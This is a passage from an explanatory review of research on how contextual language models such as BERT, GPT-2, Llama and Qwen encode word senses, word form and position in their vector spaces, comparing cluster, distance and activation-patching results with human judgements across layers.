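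He illustrates the problem with tests that linguists use to detect ambiguity. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" can't mean that one woman brought a fish and the other a weapon, so "pike" has two senses. In "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick", one man could have raised his left hand and the other his right, so "hand" has a single, general sense. With "Ellen bought some beans, and so did Harry", it is much less clear whether Ellen could have bought plants and Harry food. The tests confirm what speakers know about "pike", but they give little help with cases like "beans", where dictionaries disagree.

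Yenicelik and colleagues raise a similar doubt about WordNet at the end of their study, and Mosolova and colleagues acknowledge that their test depends on one dictionary's choices. The objection weakens any result that depends on matching WordNet, including the 0.457 and the failure to beat a single group. It doesn't explain why the algorithms found no distinct clusters with their default settings, because that result involved no dictionary. Sense divisions are also not completely arbitrary. In the Wiktionary experiments, the dictionary's number of senses was a better guide to the number of groups than the silhouette score was, even though the scoring used WordNet's senses.

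### Comparing distances with people's judgements

Researchers can ask people how related two uses of a word are, which avoids relying on a list of senses. These ratings are graded, like distances in a model's space, so researchers can compare the two directly.

Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, asked students to arrange the senses of 32 words on a screen, with related senses close together. They compared these layouts with the distances between sense centroids in BERT. Trott and Bergen (2021), in *RAW-C*, had 77 people rate pairs of short sentences that mostly differ in one word, such as "He saw a fruit bat" and "He saw a wooden bat". Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, repeated the design in Spanish with 131 people. Haber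 and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, collected ratings for 28 English nouns. The table shows how strongly the ratings correlated with closeness in the space and, where the study calculated it, with each other across people.

| Study | Words | Model and people | One person and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues | 32 English words | 0.57 | – |
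| Trott and Bergen | 112 English words | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Rivière and colleagues | 102 Spanish nouns | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Haber and Poesio | 28 English nouns | 0.69 | – |

Distance therefore matches people's judgements fairly well. Of the 12 encoders Rivière and colleagues tested, the largest did best, but none agreed with the average rating as well as individual people did.

Two uses of the same sense lie further apart in the space than people's ratings would predict, and two unrelated meanings lie closer together. Every model in the Spanish study had this bias. Whether two Spanish sentences used the same sense explained 61% of the variance in the average ratings, while distance in the main model's best layer explained 36%. In the English data, sense labels and whether the senses were related together explained 66%, while the distances from BERT and ELMo together explained 37%.

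Trott and Bergen could predict from people's ratings alone, with 87% accuracy, whether two uses shared a dictionary sense, which complicates the objection to dictionaries. For the fairly clear distinctions in these studies, people seem to perceive something like a boundary between senses, while the model's space changes gradually.

Rivière and colleagues suggest that this happens because every occurrence of an ambiguous word starts from the same static vector, which mixes all its meanings, and context may never fully separate them. *Let's Play Mono-Poly* (Garí Soler and Apidianaki, 2021) compared ten uses of a word that has one sense, such as "hotel", with ten uses of a single sense of an ambiguous word, such as "room" meaning a chamber. On average, BERT's vectors for the ten uses were less alike when the word was ambiguous, even though the sense never changed. This fits Rivière and colleagues'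 explanation, but the ambiguous words may also appear in more varied sentences, which would have the same effect.

### Related and unrelated meanings

Linguists call meanings homonymous if they are unrelated, like the two kinds of bat, and polysemous if they are related, like "chicken" the bird and "chicken" the meat. Most words are polysemous to some degree, and homonymy is much rarer. Nair and colleagues found that homonymous senses lie further apart in BERT than polysemous ones. A classifier trained on the vectors scored an average F1 of 0.99 on homonymous pairs and 0.75 on polysemous pairs. The researchers themselves decided which pairs were homonymous, so the comparison is exploratory.

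Haber and Poesio found the same order. The table gives average similarity, as ratings from 0 to 1 for people and as cosines for the models. The same-sense figures are for polysemous words.

| | Same sense | Related senses | Unrelated meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| BERT-large | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| ELMo | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

In BERT-large, unrelated meanings of a word are clearly further apart than related senses. The average cosine similarity between uses of related senses is only 0.04 lower than between two uses of the same sense, which leaves little room for a gap between related senses.

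Trott and Bergen, however, found that the models distinguished homonymy from polysemy only marginally at best, and the difference was not statistically significant. They point out that Nair and colleagues used natural sentences from SemCor, which contain more clues than a single changed word. Two other differences may matter as much. Nair and colleagues compared centroids, which average out the peculiarities of individual sentences, and Trott and Bergen analysed BERT together with ELMo, whose vectors hardly distinguish the two cases in the table above. On balance, the evidence suggests that unrelated meanings separate better than related ones, at least in BERT.

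Clustering gives similar results. Haber and Poesio grouped BERT-large's vectors with an algorithm that repeatedly merges the closest groups. For "magazine", it placed the ammunition container well apart from the three publishing senses. For "newspaper", it separated the company from the physical object but split sentences about the contents between them. It did well on words like "lamb" (the animal and the meat) and consistently failed on words like "beer" (the drink and its container). Haber and Poesio had only a couple of sentences for each sense and chose the settings that worked best, so these results are only suggestive.

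Ambiguity may be a matter of degree. In *Word Sense Clustering and Clusterability*, McCarthy, Apidianaki and Erk (2016) place words on a continuum from clear ambiguity to vague variations on one general meaning. They try to locate each word by how easily its uses divide into groups. Garí Soler and Apidianaki applied the idea to BERT. The uses of "rock" should divide easily into stone and music, but those of "book" are harder to divide because the text and the object are closely connected.

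One study took 56 words with ten uses each, clustered BERT's vectors for each word, and computed the silhouette score in the full space. It then compared these scores with how well annotators had agreed when rating the similarity of the same uses. The correlation reached 0.69 in the best layer, so words whose uses form tighter groups in BERT tend to have meanings that people can tell apart more easily. Ten uses per word is a small sample, and reporting the best layer inflates the correlation. Still, the result suggests that the answer varies by word. BERT's vectors for a word like "rock" may form nearly separate clusters, while those for a word like "book" may blend into one another.

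## How word form and sentence position shape the neighbourhoods

Two occurrences of "bank" may lie close together because they have the same meaning, the same spelling or the same position in the sentence. Two of the three parts of BERT's input vector, the position vector and the passage marker, have nothing to do with meaning. Traces of those parts, and of the spelling, could still affect which points are neighbours many layers later.

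### Whether a word's occurrences stay together

In 2019 Mickus and colleagues reasoned that in a space organised by meaning, occurrences of the same word should at least lie near one another. They fed a collection of older books to BERT-large, two sentences at a time, took every token's vector from the last layer, and grouped the vectors by word type.

They measured the groups with a quicker version of the silhouette score that uses distances to centroids. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a token's distance from the centroid of its own word and b is its distance from the nearest centroid of any other word. It is negative when a token is closer to another word's centroid than to its own. For example, an occurrence of "dog" that is 10 units from the "dog" centroid and 8 from the "dogs" centroid scores (8 − 10) / 10, or −0.2.

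This was true of 25.9% of tokens. The median score was only 0.08, and for 10% of word types every token scored below zero. On average, tokens were nearer to their own centroid than to the closest other centroid, but the gap was small. Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.121.

The test is strict because each token has only one centroid of its own and thousands of others it could be closer to. If the vectors ignored word identity, nearly every token would fail. The nearest other centroid may also belong to a closely related word such as "dogs", which is hardly a mistake about meaning. Ambiguity explains some of the low scores, since words with more definitions in Wiktionary scored lower, but many tokens of words with a single meaning also had negative scores.

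Averaging removes much of this scatter. Mickus and colleagues averaged each word's vectors and found that the cosines of 2,290 word pairs had a correlation of 0.705 with human similarity ratings, against 0.669 for word2vec. A word's average vector is therefore a good guide to its meaning, even though the vectors for individual occurrences lie far from it.

### How the sentence marker reaches the last layer

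Mickus and colleagues suspected that some of the straying came from the marker that labels each word as part of the first or second sentence. After each step, whether attention or the small network, BERT adds the step's output to the incoming vector, which is called a residual connection. It then rescales the resulting vector by subtracting the mean of its numbers, dividing by their standard deviation σ, multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain g, and adding a learned constant.

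Suppose the incoming vector is w + s, where w holds the word and position and s is the marker. If F is the step's output, the rescaled vector is

g × (F + w + s − mean) / σ + constant

Multiplying this out gives one term equal to (g / σ) × s, a scaled copy of the marker. The next step scales the copy again in the same way. After L steps it has become

(g₁ × g₂ × … × g_L) / (σ₁ × σ₂ × … × σ_L) × s

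For example, if one coordinate of the marker is 0.1, the gain is 0.9 and σ is 1.2, the copy shrinks to 0.075 after one step and 0.056 after two. The gains are the same for every token, so all the words in a sentence shift in the same direction, though not by exactly the same amount. Words in the other sentence shift in a different direction. In "My dog barks. It is a pooch", the shift could move "dog" away from "pooch" and towards "barks".

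The derivation proves that a copy of the marker is present, but it doesn't give the copy's size, and the other terms might cancel it. In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) later measured what each part of BERT-base contributes to its vectors, as shares that add up to 1. The input's share is dominant at first but only 0.045 in the last layer. That share covers the word, the position and the marker together, so the marker's direct trace is probably small by then. The marker can also act indirectly, because it affects attention from the first layer on.

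### How much the marker changes similarity

The 2019 study has three tests of this, and they point to very different sizes.

To test whether the marker for first or second sentence affects word vectors, Mickus and colleagues split each word's occurrences by sentence. They measured how far the vectors in each half lay from their own centroid and from the other half's. The vectors always fitted their own centroid better, with a Cohen's d of 0.527. But a set of points always has a smaller average squared distance to its own centroid than to any other point, so some difference would appear even without a marker. If a word has five occurrences in each half and the marker has no effect, the expected squared distance is still 50% larger to the other half's centroid. With a thousand occurrences in each half, it is only 0.2% larger. Mickus and colleagues did find smaller differences for frequent words,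 as would be expected from chance alone. A random split would have shown how much of the 0.527 the marker explains.

In the second test, they compared the cosines between words in first sentences with those between words in second sentences. The cosines were slightly higher in first sentences, but the difference was tiny (Cohen's d = 0.011). For word2vec, which has no markers or positions, d was 0.002.

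The third test shows the largest practical effect. Mickus and colleagues added up the vectors in each of two sentences and used the cosine between the sums to predict how closely people thought the sentences were related. The table gives the correlations on two standard datasets.

| Method | STS | SICK-R |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, both sentences in one input | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| BERT, each sentence on its own | 0.48 | 0.59 |
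| word2vec | 0.37 | 0.53 |

BERT performs worse than word2vec when it is given both sentences at once. The marker may contribute, but attention also mixes the two sentences in a joint input, and Coenen and colleagues had shown that joining sentences can move a word towards the wrong sense. Giving both sentences the same marker would separate the two explanations. Either explanation is a reason to embed sentences separately before comparing them.

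### Position in decoders

Decoders such as GPT-2 and Llama have no sentence marker, but they still encode word order. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to its input, as BERT does. Llama adds no position vector and instead uses rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys inside attention so that their dot product depends on how far apart two words are.

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured position effects in both kinds of model. They averaged the vectors at each position over thousands of texts, then subtracted the overall mean. The averaging largely cancels out differences between texts and leaves the effect of position. To measure the strength of this effect, they compared the spread of the position averages with that of the full vectors, each along its own direction of greatest spread, and averaged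 the result over layers.

| Model | Relative strength of position |
|---|---|
| BERT | 0.76–0.78 |
| GPT-2 | 0.76–0.84 |
| BLOOM | 0.30–0.31 |
| Llama 2 | 0.07–0.21 |

Position effects are as strong in GPT-2 as in BERT, but much weaker in Llama 2. The measure covers only the strongest directions, so a value of 0.8 doesn't mean that position makes up 80% of a vector. In all these models, position varies along only about 9 to 13 dimensions. In BERT and GPT-2, those dimensions are almost at right angles to the differences between texts, so position can add to a distance without making two texts look more alike in topic.

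Residual connections can't fully explain these effects. In GPT-2, a token's vectors before and after the first layer are nearly at right angles, yet the position pattern continues through the later layers.

Some of the information about position comes from processing text left to right. If attention simply averaged the words so far, the averages at the tenth and eleventh words would be very similar because they would have ten words in common. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reports that nearby positions do have more similar vectors in decoders with no position encoding, even before training. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports a small effect of absolute position on attention in Llama, Qwen and Mistral. In Llama, the effect was about the same for ordinary text as for random tokens. Letting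 the models attend in both directions removed 65% to 91% of the effect.

*Lost in Context?* (2022) found unusually high similarity between sentence-initial words in ELMo and in models related to BERT. Elsewhere in a sentence, position matters less in higher layers. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained small models and found the five nearest neighbours of each word occurrence. In higher layers, these neighbours came from increasingly different positions in their sentences.

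### Spelling inside a single word's clusters

Spelling has a much larger effect than position on how a word's uses group together. In *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021) clustered BERT-base's vectors for words such as "plane", including forms like the plural. They compared the clusters with three other groupings of the same English sentences. They scored each match on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

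| Grouping | Layer 1 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Senses, from human judgements | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Exact spelling of the word | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Place in the sentence (start, middle or end) | 0.00 | 0.01 |

In the first layer, the clusters group words almost entirely by spelling. Even in the last layer, they match spelling three times as well as sense. When Laicher and colleagues replaced each target word with its dictionary form and left the rest of the sentence alone, the match with spelling in layer 12 fell to 0.08 and the match with sense rose to 0.16. Differences in spelling had therefore hidden some of the sense information, but removing them did not produce good sense clusters.

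The correction helped more in German, where the texts came from two periods with different spelling conventions. For example, the word for a farm implement appeared as both "Ackergeräth" and "Ackergerät". Laicher and colleagues used the clusters to estimate how much each word's meaning had changed between the periods. In layer 12, the correction raised the correlation between these estimates and human judgements from 0.12 to 0.62.

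Word form already affects the table of input vectors. Among the 200 groups that Grindrod and Grindrod found in RoBERTa's table, some contained only capitalised words, and others only words ending in "-ing" or "-ly". Two groups consisted of first names such as Michael, John and Robert, one with tokens that follow a space and the other with tokens that don't.

### Which words fill a neighbourhood

Most of a point's neighbours may be other occurrences of the same word. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) tested this in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer decoder. Each sample contained 10,000 Wikipedia passages that broke off at a noun. Some samples repeated a few nouns many times, and others used thousands of nouns a few times each.

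They used 25 nouns with 400 passages each, and for each occurrence of a noun they took its 399 nearest neighbours, matching the number of other occurrences of that noun. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of these neighbours were the same noun, regardless of how varied the sample was. In the last layers, the share fell to about 0.2 to 0.4 for the most varied samples, still far above the chance level of less than one in a thousand.

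A noun's occurrences can form a tight cloud and still be arranged by meaning, with different senses in different parts of the cloud and the clouds of related nouns nearby. A small neighbourhood therefore shows how one word varies, while a large one shows how different words relate, and confusing the two can reverse a result.

### Nouns, prepositions and dimensionality

Intrinsic dimensionality is the number of independent directions in which a set of points really varies. A curved sheet has an intrinsic dimensionality of 2, even though each point on it has three coordinates. Osman and colleagues estimated it from the ratio of a point's distances to two of its neighbours, such as the 64th and 128th nearest. In d dimensions, the number of points within a radius grows with the radius to the power d, so the radius must grow by a factor of 2^(1/d) to take in twice as many points. This factor is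 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten, so a ratio close to 1 suggests many dimensions.

On ordinary samples of 10,000 noun occurrences and 10,000 preposition occurrences, nouns had the higher dimensionality in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. The samples differed greatly in vocabulary, so this result doesn't show that nouns have richer meanings. The noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words, each occurring about four times on average. A noun's neighbourhood of 128 points therefore had to consist almost entirely of other words, and the estimate reflected the variety of the vocabulary. The preposition sample contained only about 43 different words, each occurring over 230 times on average. A neighbourhood of the same size could consist entirely of uses of "of", so the estimate mostly reflected how a single preposition varies with its context.

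Osman and colleagues used 25 words from each class and 400 occurrences of each word, so in either class all 128 neighbours could be occurrences of the same word. With these samples, prepositions had the higher dimensionality, which agrees with Ethayarajh's finding that words like "of" and "to" vary most with context.

The switch happens at a predictable point. With N samples and n different words, each word occurs N/n times, so a neighbourhood of k points must start to include other words once n reaches N/k. For 10,000 samples and 128 neighbours, this is about 78 words. Osman and colleagues found the change at the predicted point in all eight decoders they tested, and with a second method of estimating dimensionality. A difference in dimensionality between two kinds of text is therefore hard to interpret unless the samples have similar numbers of distinct words.

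### Why BERT looks less orderly than Qwen

A quarter of BERT-large's tokens are closer to another word's centroid than to their own, while in most of Qwen3-8B's layers a noun's nearest neighbours are nearly all occurrences of the same noun. These results are compatible, partly because the tests measure different things. A word whose occurrences form a long, thin cloud can do badly on the centroid test and well on the neighbour test. Suppose one word's occurrences lie at each whole number from 0 to 10 on a line, and another word's are bunched at 12. The first word's centroid is at 5, so its occurrence at 10 is 5 units from its own centroid and only 2 from the other, which gives it a silhouette score of −0.6. Yet the nearest neighbour of that occurrence, at 9, is the same word.

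The two studies also used different comparison sets. Mickus and colleagues compared each token with every word type in the corpus, including inflected forms, punctuation and word fragments. Osman and colleagues used only randomly chosen common nouns, few of which would be very similar to each other.

Mickus and colleagues also looked only at BERT's last layer. Qwen's neighbourhoods are mixed in its last layer too, though the cause may differ. Voita and colleagues trained models with the same design on the same text, changing only the task. In the model that predicted the next word, the share of a token's neighbours that were the same word kept falling towards the top layers, as information about the next word built up. In the model that filled in blanks, as BERT does, that share fell and then recovered in the top layers. The drop in Qwen's last layers fits the first pattern. BERT's last layer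 should be in the recovery phase, so the stricter test is a more likely reason for its poor result.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in decoders the exact token is hardest to recover in the middle layers, where Osman and colleagues found almost pure neighbourhoods. One possible reason for the difference is that recovering the exact token requires telling "dog" from "Dog" and "dogs", which a sample of random nouns seldom requires. The paper also reports that shared wording makes texts with different meanings look too similar at every depth.

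### One word in two senses against two synonyms

To compare the effects of form and meaning directly, a researcher has to vary one while holding the other fixed. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, did so with 407 ambiguous words from SemCor and nine models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They built four kinds of sentence pair:

- the same word in the same sense
- the same word in two different senses
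- two synonyms
- two unrelated words

They compared the activity of the neurons in each layer's small network, not the layer's output vectors. In all nine models, the average cosine was higher for one word in two senses than for two synonyms. In Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter version, for example, it was 0.117 for the former and 0.076 for the latter. They summarise the difference as a ratio:

R = (same word, different sense − synonyms) / (same word, same sense − unrelated words)

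If sharing a form adds F to the cosine and sharing a meaning adds M, the ratio is R = (F − M) / (F + M). A ratio of 0 means form and meaning matter equally, and 1 means only form matters. Form's share of the total is (1 + R) / 2, which gives the percentages below.

| Model | R, first layer | R, last layer | Form's share, first layer | Form's share, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 87% | 65% |
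| BERT-base | 0.66 | 0.21 | 83% | 60% |
| ELECTRA, another encoder | 0.69 | 0.54 | 84% | 77% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 96% | 64% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.91 | 0.26 | 96% | 63% |

The influence of meaning grows with depth but doesn't exceed that of form in any of these models. The figures probably overstate the role of form somewhat. WordNet's synonyms are rarely exact, which lowers the synonym score. SemCor's labels contain errors, so some pairs marked as different senses may share one. In a decoder, the activity at "bank" can't reflect a clue that comes later in the sentence. That limit can't explain the results for encoders, which can use later words but show the same ordering.

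The effect of form is also concentrated in a few directions. Ait Hou and Hwa looked for directions that separate a word from its synonyms. Removing 20 of them closed 37% to 51% of the gap between the two conditions, and removing 50 reversed the gap.

### Features that ignore sense

Single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. But a neuron that responds to both river banks and financial banks may simply be responding to the word "bank".

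Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate overlapping concepts. These are additional networks that learn to rebuild a model's vectors from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Ait Hou and Hwa counted a feature as sense-blind for a word if it was active for both senses and its average activity differed between them by less than half a standard deviation (a Cohen's d below 0.5). In GPT-2, 18% to 32% of the features active for an ambiguous word were sense-blind, depending on the layer. A dictionary four times as large gave similar figures, so a shortage of features is probably not the cause.

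These percentages are rough because Ait Hou and Hwa had only 5 to 15 sentences for each sense. With ten per sense, a feature unrelated to the difference would still exceed the threshold by chance about a quarter of the time, and one modestly related to it could fall below the threshold.

A sense-blind feature also doesn't have to detect a particular word. One of Ait Hou and Hwa's examples was sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes word form, but a feature active on nearly half of all inputs can't identify any one of those words. It may track something more general, such as a grammatical pattern.

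## How the arrangement changes across layers and whether the model uses it

In 2019 Coenen and colleagues ran their centroid test for word senses on every layer of BERT-base, and accuracy rose steadily from the first layer to the last. Most later studies found that a layer other than the last was best for word senses.

The distance between two vectors may have no effect on what the model does next. To test whether the model uses the arrangement, researchers have changed the vectors and checked whether the model's predictions change too.

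### The best layer depends on the model and the test

In the 2019 study, Coenen and colleagues trained a probe to bring out differences in word sense. It improved the scores of earlier layers much more than the score of the last one, which suggests that the early layers held more information about sense than their original scores showed.

*LMMS Reloaded* (2021) compared layers as sources of sense vectors learned from SemCor. BERT-base scored 53.1 with its last layer and 57.0 with the sixth layer from the end. XLNet-large scored 27.9 with its last layer and 59.0 with its best, the 18th from the end. For RoBERTa and ALBERT, the best layer scored roughly 2 to 5 points higher than the last.

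The most informative layer of a model can depend on what is being measured. Rivière and colleagues tested each layer of BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, on 812 sentence pairs. Distances in layer 6 were the best guide to whether two uses of a noun had the same sense. Distances in layer 12 agreed best with people's ratings of how related the uses were, though layer 7 did almost as well. In a comparison of 12 encoders, agreement with people's ratings rose across the layers and then levelled off in the BERT and RoBERTa families, but rose and then fell in the ALBERT family. The differences between families were much weaker in English.

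Ma and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 21 models and 100 English homonyms. GPT-4o wrote ten sentences for each of a homonym's two senses. For every layer, the researchers computed a disambiguation score:

D = (same-sense similarity − baseline) − (different-sense similarity − baseline)

Similarity here is 90 degrees minus the angle between two vectors. Each baseline is the similarity between random words from the same sentences. A score of 18.5 means that, after the correction, uses with different senses are on average 18.5 degrees further apart than uses with the same sense.

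| Model | Type | Best layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Encoder | 7 of 12 | 18.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Encoder | 12 of 24 | 25.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | Encoder | 21 of 24 | 13.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | Decoder | 48 of 48 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Decoder | 6 of 28 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Decoder | 8 of 28 | 14.0 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that no depth is best for all models. The best depth can also vary within one model, since Llama-3.2-3B separated Chinese homonyms best at layer 23. Grammar also contributes to the scores. Homonyms whose senses are different parts of speech, such as "fly" (the insect or the verb), almost always scored higher than those whose senses are both nouns or both verbs.

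BERT-base peaks at layer 7 on the disambiguation score and at layer 12 on the centroid test, perhaps because the two tests treat scale differently. If same-sense uses are 30 degrees apart and different-sense uses are 50, a later layer that halves both angles lowers the disambiguation score from 20 to 10. The centroid test depends only on which centroid is closer, so its accuracy need not change. Subtracting the baselines doesn't correct for this, because the two baselines should be nearly equal and mostly cancel. A falling score is therefore weak evidence that a layer has lost information about sense.

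### Reading the sentence twice

Decoders have the added problem that a word's vector can't reflect clues that come later in the sentence. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, avoided this by giving Llama 2 each sentence twice in a row and taking the word's vector from the second copy, after the model had processed the whole sentence once.

Their test is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Their program answers yes if the cosine similarity of the word's two vectors is above a threshold, which they set separately for each layer using 638 practice pairs. Guessing gets 50% of the 1,400 test pairs right, and people get 80%.

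| Model and input | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, sentence once | 11 of 32 | 63.6% |
| Llama 2, sentence twice | 8 of 32 | 68.1% |
| BERT-large, sentence once | 22 of 24 | 71.0% |

Repeating the sentence removed more than half of Llama 2's deficit, so much of a decoder's weakness on such tests comes from the missing context. The overall pattern across layers didn't change. Llama 2's accuracy still rose in the lower layers and then declined, although it remained above chance at the top.

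Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to training on next-word prediction. To check, they measured accuracy using the vector of the word just before the target in the second copy. In "the bank of the river the bank of the river", that word is the "the" before the second "bank". Accuracy with this vector kept rising through the layers, as expected if a decoder's upper layers replace information about the current word with information about the next one. Voita and colleagues had found the same shift in small models. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) describes work by Skean and others that also attributes differences between layers to the training task, though they used general benchmarks rather than ambiguous words.

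### Distances narrow while predictions diverge

Scott and colleagues measured distances and predictions together in three decoders: GPT-2 Small with 12 layers, Llama-3.2-3B with 28 and Qwen2.5-32B with 64. They used homonyms, such as "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine, and words whose meaning has drifted, such as "cloud" in the sky and "cloud" for storing photos. Each model had 156 to 167 sentence pairs for homonyms and 86 to 94 for drifted words. They kept only pairs that led the model to clearly different next-word predictions.

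Their first measure is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the word's two vectors. The second uses the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A decoder normally multiplies its last-layer vector by a table to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same with a vector from an earlier layer, showing what the model would predict if it stopped there. Scott and colleagues then compared the two predictions using KL divergence, the measure of mismatch that t-SNE also uses. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit.

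The table shows the results for homonyms. The GPT-2 figures are averages and the others are medians. Some KL values for the two larger models were infinite, so the researchers ranked them on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Cosine distance | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 Small | KL divergence | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
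| Llama-3.2-3B | Cosine distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | KL rank | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Cosine distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | KL rank | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

In all three models, the two uses were furthest apart in the middle layers and closer together in the late ones, while the predictions differed most in the late layers. Drifted words followed the same pattern. In GPT-2, their distances were 0.064 in the early layers, 0.188 in the middle and 0.153 in the late ones. In Qwen's last layer, however, the distance rose steeply again. Scott and colleagues conclude that the late layers keep the distinction between senses in a form that cosine distance largely misses.

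*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers, when read as predictions, mostly favour the ten most frequent tokens, which make up about a quarter of all text. Predictions from different contexts therefore differ little in these layers, which explains the low KL divergence.

The high values in late layers are harder to interpret, because KL divergence depends on the length of a vector and cosine distance does not. Suppose a vocabulary has two words, and a model gives them logits of 2 and 1 in one context and 1 and 2 in another. The cosine distance is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.46. If both vectors become ten times longer, the cosine distance is still 0.2, but the KL divergence is 10.

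Vectors in these decoders tend to grow longer with depth, because each layer adds to the running total. The models rescale the vector before making their actual prediction, but Scott and colleagues don't mention that step in their description of the logit lens. If they left it out, some of the late rise in KL divergence is due to vector length. The infinite values also suggest an effect of length, because they arose where a layer put nearly all the probability on one token, and a model seldom gives one token that much probability after a word like "bank".

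### The word-order control

The two vectors for "crane" might differ because the word has a different position or grammatical role in each sentence. To check this, Scott and colleagues measured ordinary words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". They ran this control only in Llama.

| Median cosine distance in Llama | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
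|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Reordered sentences | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |

The homonyms were further apart in every layer, so word order alone can't explain their separation. But the two sentences for a homonym also contain different words, while the reordered sentences contain the same ones. A stricter control would compare a word used in the same sense in two unrelated sentences. Ma and colleagues' score includes that comparison. Llama-3.2-3B scores highest at layer 6, which Scott and colleagues count as an early layer.

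The control also suggests that the late narrowing in Llama may be a general shrinking of distances, unrelated to word senses. Between the middle and late layers, the distance fell by 12% for homonyms and by 15% for the reordered sentences. Homonyms were therefore about 2.4 times as far apart as the control words in the middle layers and 2.5 times as far apart in the late ones. Qwen's distances fell by a third, but there is no control to compare them with.

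### Swapping one state for another

Activation patching tests whether a vector affects the output. A researcher runs the model on one sentence and saves the vector at a chosen word and layer. They then run the model on a second sentence and replace the vector at the same position and layer with the saved one. The remaining layers run as usual. If the prediction shifts towards the one for the first sentence, the saved vector contains something that the prediction depends on.

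The method requires both sentences to have the same number of words up to the swap, though the words themselves can differ. Scott and colleagues had 66 to 86 suitable homonym pairs per model. Their example is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". After each swap, they counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens were also in the top ten for the sentence that supplied the vector.

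| Share of top ten tokens matching the source | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

The "bank" example is puzzling because the clue comes after the word in both sentences, so a decoder's two vectors for "bank" are identical and swapping them can't change anything. A swap could have an effect only from "money" and "fishing" onward. The same problem affects the distance measurements, which included "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". The paper doesn't explain how it dealt with such pairs.

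The near-total effect in late layers follows largely from how a decoder works. The model computes its next-token prediction at each position only from the last-layer vector at that position, so swapping that vector replaces the prediction completely, however close the two vectors are. Swaps in the middle layers are a better test because the later layers can still use the original sentence and could restore the original prediction. Even so, at least two-thirds of the top tokens matched the source after these swaps, so the middle-layer vectors already contain much of what determines the next word.

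This is good evidence that the states matter, but it doesn't show that the distance between them does. A swap replaces the whole vector, including whatever it contains about grammar, position and neighbouring words. The output also depends on the direction in which two vectors differ, not just how far apart they are. A small difference can change the prediction if the output table gives it a lot of weight, and a large one may do nothing. For example, Timkey and van Schijndel found that deleting a coordinate that dominates cosine similarity in GPT-2's last layer hardly changed the predictions. To test distance itself, a researcher would have to move the vectors for two senses closer together without changing anything else about them.

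Another of Scott and colleagues' experiments suggests that the vectors for two contexts can stay almost as far apart even when the difference between the model's predictions nearly disappears. They set the state at one layer to zero and measured how much of the difference between the two contexts remained in later layers. In Llama, the distance between the vectors fell by only 4% to 14%, but the KL divergence between the predictions fell by 95% to 100%. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer eliminated both the distance and the divergence. They couldn't explain why Llama differed from Qwen, which has a very similar design, so the result needs repeating in other models.

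### Interfering with one sense at a time

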